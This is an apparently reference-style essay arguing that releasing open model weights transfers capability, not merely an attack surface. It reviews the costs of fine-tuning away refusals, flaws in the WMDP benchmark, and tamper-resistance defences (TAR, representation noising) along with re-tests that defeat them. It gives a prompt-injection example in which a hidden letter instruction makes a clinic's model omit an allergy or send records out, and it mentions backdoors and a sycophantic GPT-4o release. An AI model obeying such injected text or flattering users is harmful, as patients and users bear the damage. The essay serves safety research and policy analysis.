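# Released model weights as a capability transfer rather than an attack surface

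## Weights, safety training and the measurement of dangerous knowledge

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The most advanced ones trail the best proprietary models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals with further training. Researchers describe the resulting risk in two ways. In the first, the refusals are a defence that attackers may breach, so the task is to strengthen them. In the second, release is a capability transfer in which the recipient gets whatever anyone can make the weights do at low cost, and the refusals are only a default setting.

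The freedom to change the model is also the main reason to release it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who could never afford that adapt released models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking, and run them on their own devices so that sensitive data stays there.

### What training does to the weights

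A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and gives a probability for each token that could come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the function. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file and fits on a single graphics processor with 80GB of memory. The smaller runs on systems with as little as 16GB. The facts a model has stored and its habit of refusing certain requests both depend on the same weights, and no separate part of the file holds safety rules.

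Pretraining sets most of those numbers. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text and penalises it for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. Writing θ for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens, the penalty (the "loss") is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and each training step nudges every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

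where η is a small step size. OpenAI used trillions of tokens, and the run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, on the evidence that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, collected.

Safety training then teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful requests, even when a user tries a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the refusals. OpenAI gave the gpt-oss models this training in the same phase that taught them to reason at length and use tools. OpenAI says the models follow its safety policies "by default", and that other people will make their own decisions about keeping their systems safe.

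Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In a harmless example of fine-tuning, they then trained two of these models on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions, roughly one fifteen-thousandth as much data, to see whether practice with the format would raise their test scores.

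All three kinds of training adjust the model's current weights, though they differ in their data, amount and exact objective. Safety training is a sort of fine-tuning. Someone who has the weights can therefore continue training from where the developer stopped, towards a goal of their own, without repeating the pretraining. How far a given amount of fine-tuning gets them is an empirical question, and it depends a good deal on what the model learned in pretraining.

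### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model stays on computers that its developer controls. Users reach it through a chat page or a programming interface (an API), so every request and answer passes through the developer's systems. The developer can filter out dangerous requests and answers, watch accounts for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are and ban those who break the rules. It can also withdraw a version of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount.

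Most of these safeguards don't apply to a downloaded model. A developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but they are separate programs that the user can decline to run. Nobody sees the requests centrally. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it, and old copies keep working. OpenAI acknowledges that a determined attacker could fine-tune its gpt-oss models past their refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Casper and colleagues report that the larger gpt-oss model is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that distributes models.

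Developers keep some control after releasing a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that users can trivially disable safeguards shipped with the weights, but that these safeguards are still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that other developers can build them into their products. Halting downloads can also slow a model's spread, though it cannot reverse it.

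Some arrangements fall between releasing weights and keeping them closed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that people can run an open-weight model on their own machine or through a cloud company. The company could apply filters and bans like any other host, but only to its own customers, who can still use the same weights elsewhere. Some developers of hosted models also let customers fine-tune them through the API. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the experiments in which researchers undid safeguards by fine-tuning used such services. The developer then still holds the weights, can inspect the training data and can refuse the job.

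### Boundaries and defaults

Two terms from computer security recur in arguments about released weights. An attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can act on a system that someone else is defending. A security boundary is a barrier meant to stop an adversary from crossing it.

An online bank's attack surface, for example, includes the login page, the password-reset form and the phone app. The server check that limits each customer to her own account is a security boundary. It has to stop people who want to get past it, and it runs on a machine they do not control. The "are you sure?" message before a large transfer is a default, which the customer may switch off in her settings without breaking into anything.

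A hosted model's refusals, filters and account checks are part of a system that its provider defends. A downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware, where the user can change its refusals. Casper and colleagues nevertheless write that open-weight models have an attack surface, and that it is larger than that of closed models. The term makes sense if the developer is seen as a defender who must do all the work before release, by making unwanted changes difficult.

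Researchers call such changes tampering, which means altering a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) to change what it does. Tamper resistance is the amount of data, compute and skill needed to undo a safeguard this way. It comes in degrees, and a developer can raise it without producing a boundary in the bank's sense.

### Knowledge, skill and propensity

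"Dangerous capability" covers knowledge, skill and propensity, which respond differently to training. In baking, for example, a model that has stored the fact that yeast dies in very hot water has a piece of knowledge. If it can work out from a description of a dense, sour loaf which step went wrong, it has a skill. Its propensity is what it tends to do when someone asks for a recipe, such as providing one or recommending a bakery instead.

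Teaching a model to refuse changes its propensities, but a model that declines to discuss bread may still have every fact about yeast in its weights. Unlearning and data filtering target the knowledge itself. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model that already has it, while data filtering removes documents on a subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it from them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference between knowledge and propensity matters in practice. They argue that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a propensity such as rudeness or willingness to comply can emerge without precise information.

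Skill is the hardest of these to measure, and it may matter most for serious harm. Someone who knows the steps of a laboratory procedure may still be unable to rescue it when it fails.

### Measuring dangerous knowledge by proxy

Researchers test for dangerous knowledge in a model with a proxy benchmark, which measures harmless knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. They avoid asking about the dangerous knowledge directly because the questions and answer key of a public exam on how to build a biological weapon would instruct anyone who read them.

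*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers looked for three kinds of knowledge: research that a dangerous project would build on, topics that fall just short of being hazardous, and components of something hazardous that are of little use alone. They removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive and had the biology and chemistry questions checked a second time.

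Each question has four options, one of them correct. The tester gives the model the question with its options and takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable. Blind guessing scores 25%, so that is the effective zero of the scale. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (a − 0.25)/0.75.

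A score of 40% would thus correspond to knowing a fifth of the answers, not two fifths.

Li and colleagues tested whether the proxy tracks the sensitive knowledge it stands for. While writing the biology part, they removed 122 questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after they applied an unlearning method to it. This is decent evidence that a model's knowledge of the harmless facts tracks its knowledge of the sensitive ones, though it covers only biology and very few models. The test also compares one set of multiple-choice questions with another, so it cannot show that a high-scoring model would be of practical help to anyone.

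Li and colleagues take a low score on WMDP as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to assist with misuse. They say that a high score does not establish danger, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. WMDP tests knowledge but not skill. Even a low score needs careful interpretation when someone has trained the model to score low, because the model can retain information that no longer shows in its answers and may score the same as a model that never learned it.

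The biology part also has a cruder problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, which by the formula above is the score expected from a test-taker who knows 28% of the material. In school exams too, the correct option is often longer because it includes the qualifications that make it strictly true. The researchers also gave three models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 55% right, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, some months before WMDP came out.

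They built two stricter versions in response. The first, WMDP-Bio Robust MCQA (for multiple-choice question answering), drops every question that all three models answered correctly from the options alone. This removed 405 questions, nearly a third of the biology part, and left 868. Three models guessing independently would all have been right on only about 20. The group's own model trained on unfiltered data scored 53% on the full set and 43% on the robust one. Corrected for guessing, its estimated knowledge falls from 37% of the answers to 24%.

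That fall may not be entirely due to inflated scores. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit that found flaws in all 12 multiple-choice benchmarks it covered, cautions that success on the options alone overstates the problem, because a model can often infer the missing question from the options and then answer it without a shortcut. Some of the 405 were probably fair but easy questions. However, the robust set probably still contains some shortcuts, because it kept questions that only two of the three models could guess.

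The second version, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, stops the model from seeing the options side by side. The tester presents the question four times, each time followed by a different answer, and measures how probable the model finds that answer as a continuation. For an answer a of n tokens to a question q, the score is the average

(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

and the highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. The division by n is there because each further token adds another negative term, so a plain sum would favour short answers. Questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with an "all of the above", cannot work in this format. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 of them, leaving 1,076. A model can no longer win here by comparing the options with one another, which makes this the harder test.

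A low score on either version could still reflect unfamiliarity with the exam format rather than ignorance of biology. The fine-tuning on 36 million tokens of practice questions tested this. It raised scores on the robust set by about two percentage points for both the ordinary model and one trained on filtered data, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap between them. The original questions are still a standard benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, judges its unlearning method by accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity parts. But on the full biology set, a model that has learned only to prefer long answers can score anywhere between 25% and 46%.

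## The argument that release transfers a capability

Three claims about downloaded models support the capability-transfer view. Call anyone who has a copy of the weights its holder. The argument then runs:

1. The holder controls the copy. She can run it, alter it and leave out any filter that came with it.
2. Changing how a model behaves costs far less than training it did.
3. Nobody else can reliably detect the change, and nobody can patch the copy against the holder's wishes.
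4. Therefore, as far as the model is concerned, the limit on misuse is what the weights contain plus what the holder can add.

The qualifier "as far as the model is concerned" is needed because laws, locked laboratories and spam filters also limit misuse. The conclusion also does not establish how dangerous any particular model is, since releasing a model with little knowledge and ability transfers little capability.

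### How well the premises hold

Few people dispute that holders control their copies, but there are often several holders. The essay *Responsibility follows control* points out that one organisation may train a model, a second distribute the weights, a third fine-tune them and a fourth build them into a product. The premise is true only of people who have the file, because someone who uses that product through a web page has no more control than the customer of a hosted model.

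Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, give cost figures for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released that year. Training it took about 1.7 million processor hours, which would have cost an outsider roughly $3–6 million to rent. Other developers made a version without refusals for about $200, 15,000 to 30,000 times less. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists several similar results, including one in which researchers removed safeguards with only about a hundred training examples. It also concludes that undoing safeguards is far cheaper with public weights than through a closed model's fine-tuning service.

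The argument also assumes that the model is still capable after its refusals are removed, which the numbered version leaves out. If it weren't, it wouldn't matter how easy they were to remove. Jain and colleagues (2023), in a passage O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which further fine-tuning can remove. If safety training is such a wrapper, removing it should do little damage to the model's capabilities.

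Adding an ability is harder than removing a refusal. Gopal and colleagues spent another $20 or so training their unrestricted copy on research articles in the relevant field, and saw no appreciable gain. One cheap attempt is weak evidence, but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives a general reason to expect the same result. Increasing a model's dangerous capabilities requires suitable data, computing power and the expertise to use them, whereas bypassing an external filter requires none of these. Release therefore gives the holder the capabilities already in the weights at almost no cost, but adding to them takes further money and work.

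People usually overstate the claim about detection a little. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct, from the weights alone, which models descend from which. Researchers can use these methods on published copies, but not on copies kept on private machines. Taking the original off a website doesn't help much either. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report on widely available weights that the French developer Mistral had itself released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

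### Where the argument comes from

No single text founds the view. Its parts appeared separately, often in papers mainly about something else.

Gopal and colleagues made the strongest early statement of this argument, writing that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were. As evidence, they compared Llama 2 with its refusals to a copy without them. This supports the claim for models safeguarded by refusals, because anyone who holds the weights can remove even perfect refusals. It doesn't support the claim for a model that never learned the material, because removing refusals would not give the model that knowledge. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) drew the narrower conclusion that safety training does not effectively prevent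 misuse once a developer has released the weights, and acknowledged that later models might resist having that training undone.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the best-known essay in this area, reaches a related conclusion in a different way. It argues that a model usually cannot distinguish good uses from bad because it lacks the context. For example, a phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and include a link. The text is ordinary, and the harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. A fraudster can therefore misuse a model without removing its safety training.

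This reasoning applies equally to hosted models, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that open and closed release may not differ much in safety. They grant that a host's ability to monitor accounts is a notable advantage. They also recommend defending "attack surfaces", meaning the downstream places where people put a model's output to harmful use, such as inboxes, which spam scanners can protect. Their essay supports the view that refusals offer little protection. It gives less support to the idea that the contents of the weights set the limit on harm. For example, they say the information needed for biological weapons is already on the internet and the laboratory work is the hard part. If so, a model that lacked the information would be only slightly safer.

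Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), objected to the blanket statement and argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used. The disagreement is mostly about how many exceptions there are. Dangerous technical knowledge may be one, if it is specific enough to withhold without making the model useless for ordinary science.

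The closest wording to this view is in EHO Musings, a commentator's newsletter: "there is no security boundary inside the model". But that passage is about the systems people build around models and barely discusses release. Developers have also accepted parts of the argument. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which accompanied the company's own open-weight models, concedes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for such a release because users can train them away. Anthropic also says guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models. It opposes a ban on open weights but disputes parts of an industry letter supporting them.

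### What the two descriptions disagree about

Casper and colleagues write of an attack surface, but they grant that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They say a developer can at best hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", and they are unsure whether even that is possible. Undoing a safeguard that survives thousands of training steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also put data curation, which controls what the weights contain, first among their proposals. They therefore disagree very little about the facts with someone who holds the capability-transfer view.

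Early taxonomies of attacks on machine learning assumed a defender who keeps the model, so their terms suit a hosted service better than downloaded weights. After release, the developer can no longer act against hostile holders, who can take as much time as they like and practise on a spare copy.

The two views also differ on what counts as progress. If release exposes an attack surface, a safeguard that takes ten times as much work to remove looks like a clear improvement. On the transfer view, the tenfold increase matters only if it changes who ends up with the capability, which depends on what the same people could do without the model. Evidence could settle this disagreement. If developers could make tampering take about as much work as gaining the capability without the weights, the two views would lead to the same conclusion, because release would then transfer effectively no capability.

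### A measure of what release adds

A cost measure makes the comparison exact. It is this reference's own device, and none of the works named here uses it in this form. Fix a dangerous level of performance D, for instance a certain success rate on a demanding set of tasks. Let C₁ be the least cost at which someone can reach D with the weights, and C₀ the least cost without them. Cost covers hardware, data, labour and expert help. What the release transfers, for that level of performance, is

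C₀ − C₁

The cost with the weights has three components: s for stripping the refusals, a for adding whatever knowledge or skill the model lacks, and r for running it. A holder can always ignore the weights and take the other route, so

C₁ = min(C₀, s + a + r)

and the difference is never negative. The people whom the release newly enables are those who want to reach D and whose budget is at least C₁ but below C₀. Safety training raises s. Filtering the pretraining data raises a, if it works.

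The nearest precedent is *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023), which considers how much computation it takes to fine-tune a model to a given level of capability. It ranks potential attackers by how much each would gain, on balance, from an attack. When fine-tuning takes less computation, each one's gain rises, and an attack becomes worthwhile for more of them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that easier fine-tuning also helps defenders, for example in finding software flaws before criminals do. They expect attackers to gain more on balance, but stress how uncertain this is.

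The $3–6 million figure for Llama 2 is the cost of training a similar model from scratch, whereas C₀ is the cost of the cheapest route of any kind to the same performance, which might involve textbooks, a hired expert or another model. The factor of 15,000 or more therefore compares two ways of getting the model and is not an estimate of how much easier the release made anything dangerous.

What people can already obtain therefore matters a great deal. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that bad actors have weaker open-weight models without refusals and access to stronger hosted models with safety training. For them, C₀ is whatever it takes to reach D with that combination. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a way to protect released models, notes that an attacker with much greater resources could train or repurpose a separate model, which would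 make the released model's protection matter less. In the notation above, once s + a + r has reached C₀, raising s further achieves nothing. Chan and colleagues mention an early proof of concept by Henderson and colleagues that aimed at roughly this ceiling, by making it as hard to fine-tune a model for a harmful task as to train one for that task from scratch.

Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible, resembles C₀ − C₁. NTIA's definition compares open weights with closed models, with other technologies and with weights that are already public. But NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one. The measure shows why, because each release can lower C₀ for the next, so many releases that each looked minor at the time may add up to a large change. Twenty releases that each cut the cost by a fifth would take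 it from $1 million to about $11,500.

Testers cannot observe a least cost directly, because it is the minimum over every possible method and they try only some of them. Any measured value of C₁ or C₀ is therefore an upper bound, so an estimate of the difference can err in either direction.

### One payer and thousands of copies

So far the measure treats each person separately. In a hypothetical example, reaching some dangerous level of performance costs $50,000 per person without a certain model. The model's developer then releases its weights. They contain the relevant knowledge, but the model refuses requests for it, and removing the refusals costs $300. A hobbyist who finds the refusals annoying pays the $300 and uploads her altered copy. Five thousand people download it, and each spends $20 on computing to run it.

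Only the hobbyist paid the $300 to remove the refusals, which comes to six cents per user. If the developer had made the refusals a hundred times more expensive to remove, the cost would have been $30,000, or $6 per user. The last row of the table addresses a possible objection about filtering by covering a model that lacks the knowledge, which someone could teach it for $40,000.

| Version released | Cost of the first altered copy | That cost spread over 5,000 users | What each downloader pays |
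|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | $300 | $0.06 | $20 |
| Refusals 100 times as costly to remove | $30,000 | $6 | $20 |
| Relevant knowledge missing | $40,000 | $8 | $20 |

Once someone has shared an altered copy, downloaders pay the same $20 in every row. For a safeguard to hold against everyone, removing it has to cost more than the most willing sharer would pay, which may be far more than a typical misuser can afford. The sharer need not intend any harm. NTIA wrote that adversarial actors can remove safeguards by fine-tuning and "then freely distribute the model", which limits the value of such protections.

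The example doesn't show that a first copy will always appear. Few hobbyists would spend $30,000 on something they then give away to strangers. A group could share the cost, and Chan and colleagues discuss training methods that let many people pool their computers, but somebody has to organise it and most people would rather wait for others to pay. Hardening a safeguard can therefore delay the first copy, and in some cases prevent it, but it does almost nothing to slow the spread of a copy that already exists.

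### Objections

All security works by making attacks take more time or money. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with tools, and encryption works because guessing the key would take too long. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) likewise describes the goal of safeguards for open-weight models as raising the cost of misuse. Why should a safeguard that costs $300 to remove count as only a default setting when a safe that takes thirty minutes to open counts as a barrier?

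The objection is right that no sharp line divides the two, and the cost measure assumes as much. But a burglar has to start again on each new safe, and the noise may bring the police, whereas a model needs altering only once. People also share prompts that get past a hosted model's refusals, but the host can block those prompts when it notices them, which nobody can do on a downloaded copy. Copy protection on computer games is a closer comparison, because one person's success in breaking it serves everyone. Publishers still pay for it because a few weeks' delay can be worth money to them. A delay before the first altered copy of a model could similarly help defenders, provided they use the time. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue for more investment in tamper-resistant safeguards, saying it is far too early to dismiss them.

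A more practical objection is that removing safeguards takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do it. Most people keep the settings they are given, and someone who asks for something harmful on an impulse may give up at the first refusal.

Getting an unrestricted model still takes some effort, but less than it used to, because nobody needs to retrain a model if someone else has already uploaded an unrestricted copy. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models whose refusals have been removed by one particular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count doesn't measure how many people use them or for what. The effort of finding and running such a copy probably still deters casual misusers. It is much less likely to deter the highly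 motivated actors who concern the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since a serious attack involves steps much harder than a download. Safeguards can also be weakened by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this while fine-tuning a model for something else.

A third objection is that the sharing argument also counts against filtering, which supporters of the view tend to favour because a model that never learned something has nothing to unlock. If one person teaches the missing knowledge back and uploads the result, thousands can download that copy too. In the table, the cost per downloader is then the same $20 for the filtered model. Chan and colleagues also describe methods for merging separately fine-tuned models into one that can do more than any of them, so different people could each supply a part.

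Much of this is correct, so filtering differs from refusal training only in degree. The two may differ in how much effort the first copy takes and how many people would make that effort. Many users want to remove refusals for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction or irritation, and doing so can also remove refusals of dangerous requests. Far fewer people have a reason to teach a model how to make a weapon. They would also need a good source of that knowledge, and someone with such a source is already part of the way to D without the model. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a bottleneck the training data would be.

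A holder can also avoid retraining by giving the model documents to work from. Casper and colleagues note that a model kept from learning about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answers. A holder could share a folder of papers along with the weights. How much that helps depends on how well a model can use a text in a field it hasn't otherwise learned, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. The argument's conclusion would therefore be false if it covered only what the weights contain and left out what the holder can add.

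### Honest holders and outside attackers

The argument so far concerns holders who want the model to do harm. Most holders are honest, and they can be victims. A clinic might run a downloaded model on its own computers to summarise letters from other hospitals. An outsider could hide an instruction in one of the letters, telling the model to leave out an allergy or to send the patient's record elsewhere. This is prompt injection, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly distinguish from the misuse their essay discusses. The clinic is defending its system against an adversary who doesn't control it, so "attack surface" is the right description.

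Public weights can make the clinic's position worse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* notes that access to the weights helps adversaries find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and that these inputs can work on unmodified copies. An attacker can study a copy of the clinic's model for as long as he likes before sending a letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that malicious actors may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones.

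The clinic also has to trust whoever supplied its copy. Released models are often modified several times before they reach a user, and Casper and colleagues warn that a long chain of modifications gives a single actor more chances to insert harmful behaviour. One example is a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular input. People who download unrestricted copies from strangers run the same risk, which is another small drawback of sharing.

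Safety training can protect an honest holder of model weights because she wants to keep it. It doesn't matter to her whether a hostile person could remove it from his own copy. She needs a model that handles malicious inputs well and some proof of where her copy came from. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic records of a model's training that could provide this proof. She can also build a security boundary outside the model. If the program around a clinic's model has no way to send records out, an instruction hidden in a letter the model reads cannot make it send them.

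## Experiments on safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that further training on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' refusals, though by less than malicious training did. The finding still holds for newer models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

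In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023) argued from experiments on artificial tasks with explicit rules that fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. When they trained a model further on a task that needed a wrapped ability, it began using that ability again after only a few training steps. They warned that people could accidentally remove a safety wrapper this way.

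Artificial tasks are very different from a commercial chatbot's work, but newer results on real models mostly agree. If safety training only hid a model's harmful capabilities, a safety-trained model and its base version, which has had no safety training, should be about equally harmful after tampering. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the worst attack raised the harmfulness score of Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 0.85 and that of its base version to 0.89. Among Llama 3 models, the safety-trained versions usually scored as more harmful than the base ones, apparently because they write better answers once they comply. Safety training may therefore have some effect that tampering doesn't erase, but the effect is small and doesn't reliably make a model safer.

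### How TAR trains against an attack

Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences. The one others have re-tested most is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In TAR, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective.

1. The developer gives the model an initial safeguard. Training pushes the activations that texts on the dangerous subject produce towards fixed random values, so that the model can no longer make much use of those texts. This safeguard need not be durable.
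2. In the inner loop, the developer plays the attacker and fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps.
3. At several points along the way, the developer measures how well the attack is going and calculates which small change to the weights would make it go worse.
4. In the outer loop, the developer applies that change to the original weights, together with a change that preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The developer then discards the copy and goes back to step 2. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these rounds.

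Computing step 3 exactly would mean tracing how every original weight affects the copy through all 64 steps, which would take far too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR approximates this by calculating the change at the copy's weights and applying it to the original as if the two were the same.

The whole procedure looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

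Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after an attack, and E is an average over the attacks that the developer simulates. The developer computes L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, on D_TR, a collection of texts on the dangerous subject. This loss is low when the attack has failed. L_retain is low when the model still works well on D_retain, which contains texts on everything else. The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain set the relative importance of the two goals. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

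The term that preserves ordinary ability is

L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E[ L(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ]

where x is a text from D_retain, L is the next-token loss from pretraining, h_θ(x) is the list of activations that the text produces, and θ₀ is the model with only its initial safeguard. The squared part penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently from before.

Choosing L_TR took some experiment. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this and found that the loss shot up in the attacker's first few steps and then fell to a low level, so the attack still worked. They got better results by rewarding entropy,

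H = − Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the attacked model gives to each possible next token v. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely, so it is then producing gibberish on that subject. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed along their whole length. The version of TAR for refusals uses another loss, which rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

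### What TAR's developers found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 8B Instruct and then attacked the resulting model by fine-tuning it in up to 26 ways, which differed in their data and training settings. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and on the unrelated subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects. For comparison, it includes the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP.

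| Subject | WMDP, no safeguard | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | WMDP, Li and colleagues' method after attack (average) | MMLU, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

Corrected for guessing, the ordinary model's score on the biology questions was about 61%. After an attack, the model with Li and colleagues' method scored 53% on average and the TAR model scored 14%. A model with only TAR's initial safeguard went back up to 61.6% (before the correction) when attacked, so the simulated attacks were responsible for most of this difference. Making the model resistant also lowered its general knowledge by 7 to 13 percentage points. A gentler setting of λ_TR lowered it less but also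 gave less protection.

An average of 35.2% could mean that each of the 26 attacks recovered a little of the lost capability, or that 21 recovered none and five brought the score back to 65%. The difference matters for a released model because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR resisted some attacks better than others, and that it was weaker against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

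TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, harmful prompts succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversational quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

A tamper-resistant model should still let honest users adapt it. To test this, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the version with the biology safeguard on economics texts. Its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The version with the chemistry safeguard gained 4.2 points in economics, and its WMDP chemistry score fell slightly. These results are encouraging, but economics is an easy test because it is far from the protected subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if an honest user's data includes material on the protected subject,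 as a vaccine researcher's might, the resulting model may perform poorly in general.

### Scrambling the model's representations

Two other defences common in this literature act on a model's representations, the patterns of activations with which it encodes a text. Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced one of them, representation noising, in 2024. It trains the model so that harmful questions and answers produce something close to random noise at every layer. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but that sufficiently aggressive training could overcome the defence.

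Circuit breaking trains a model to form representations of harmful inputs that are unrelated to its original ones, which interrupts the harmful answer. It was developed in response to jailbreak prompts, and O'Brien and colleagues later combined it with data filtering. On its own, it gave no protection against fine-tuning in Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison. Harmful prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time after fine-tuning, more often than on the ordinary model. The figure for representation noising, tested on an older Llama model, was 74.5%.

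### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests of TAR and representation noising on the models that the safeguards' developers had published. They first kept the original code and settings, varying only the sources of randomness, such as the order of the training examples, over five runs of each attack.

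For TAR, Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks on the biology safeguard five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP score to about 45%. Those results were within the range that Qi and colleagues saw, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the score of the original model. For representation noising, the most successful runs at two of the three training settings produced a model about as harmful as one with no defence. In both cases, an attacker would only have had to run the same program a few more times to get these results.

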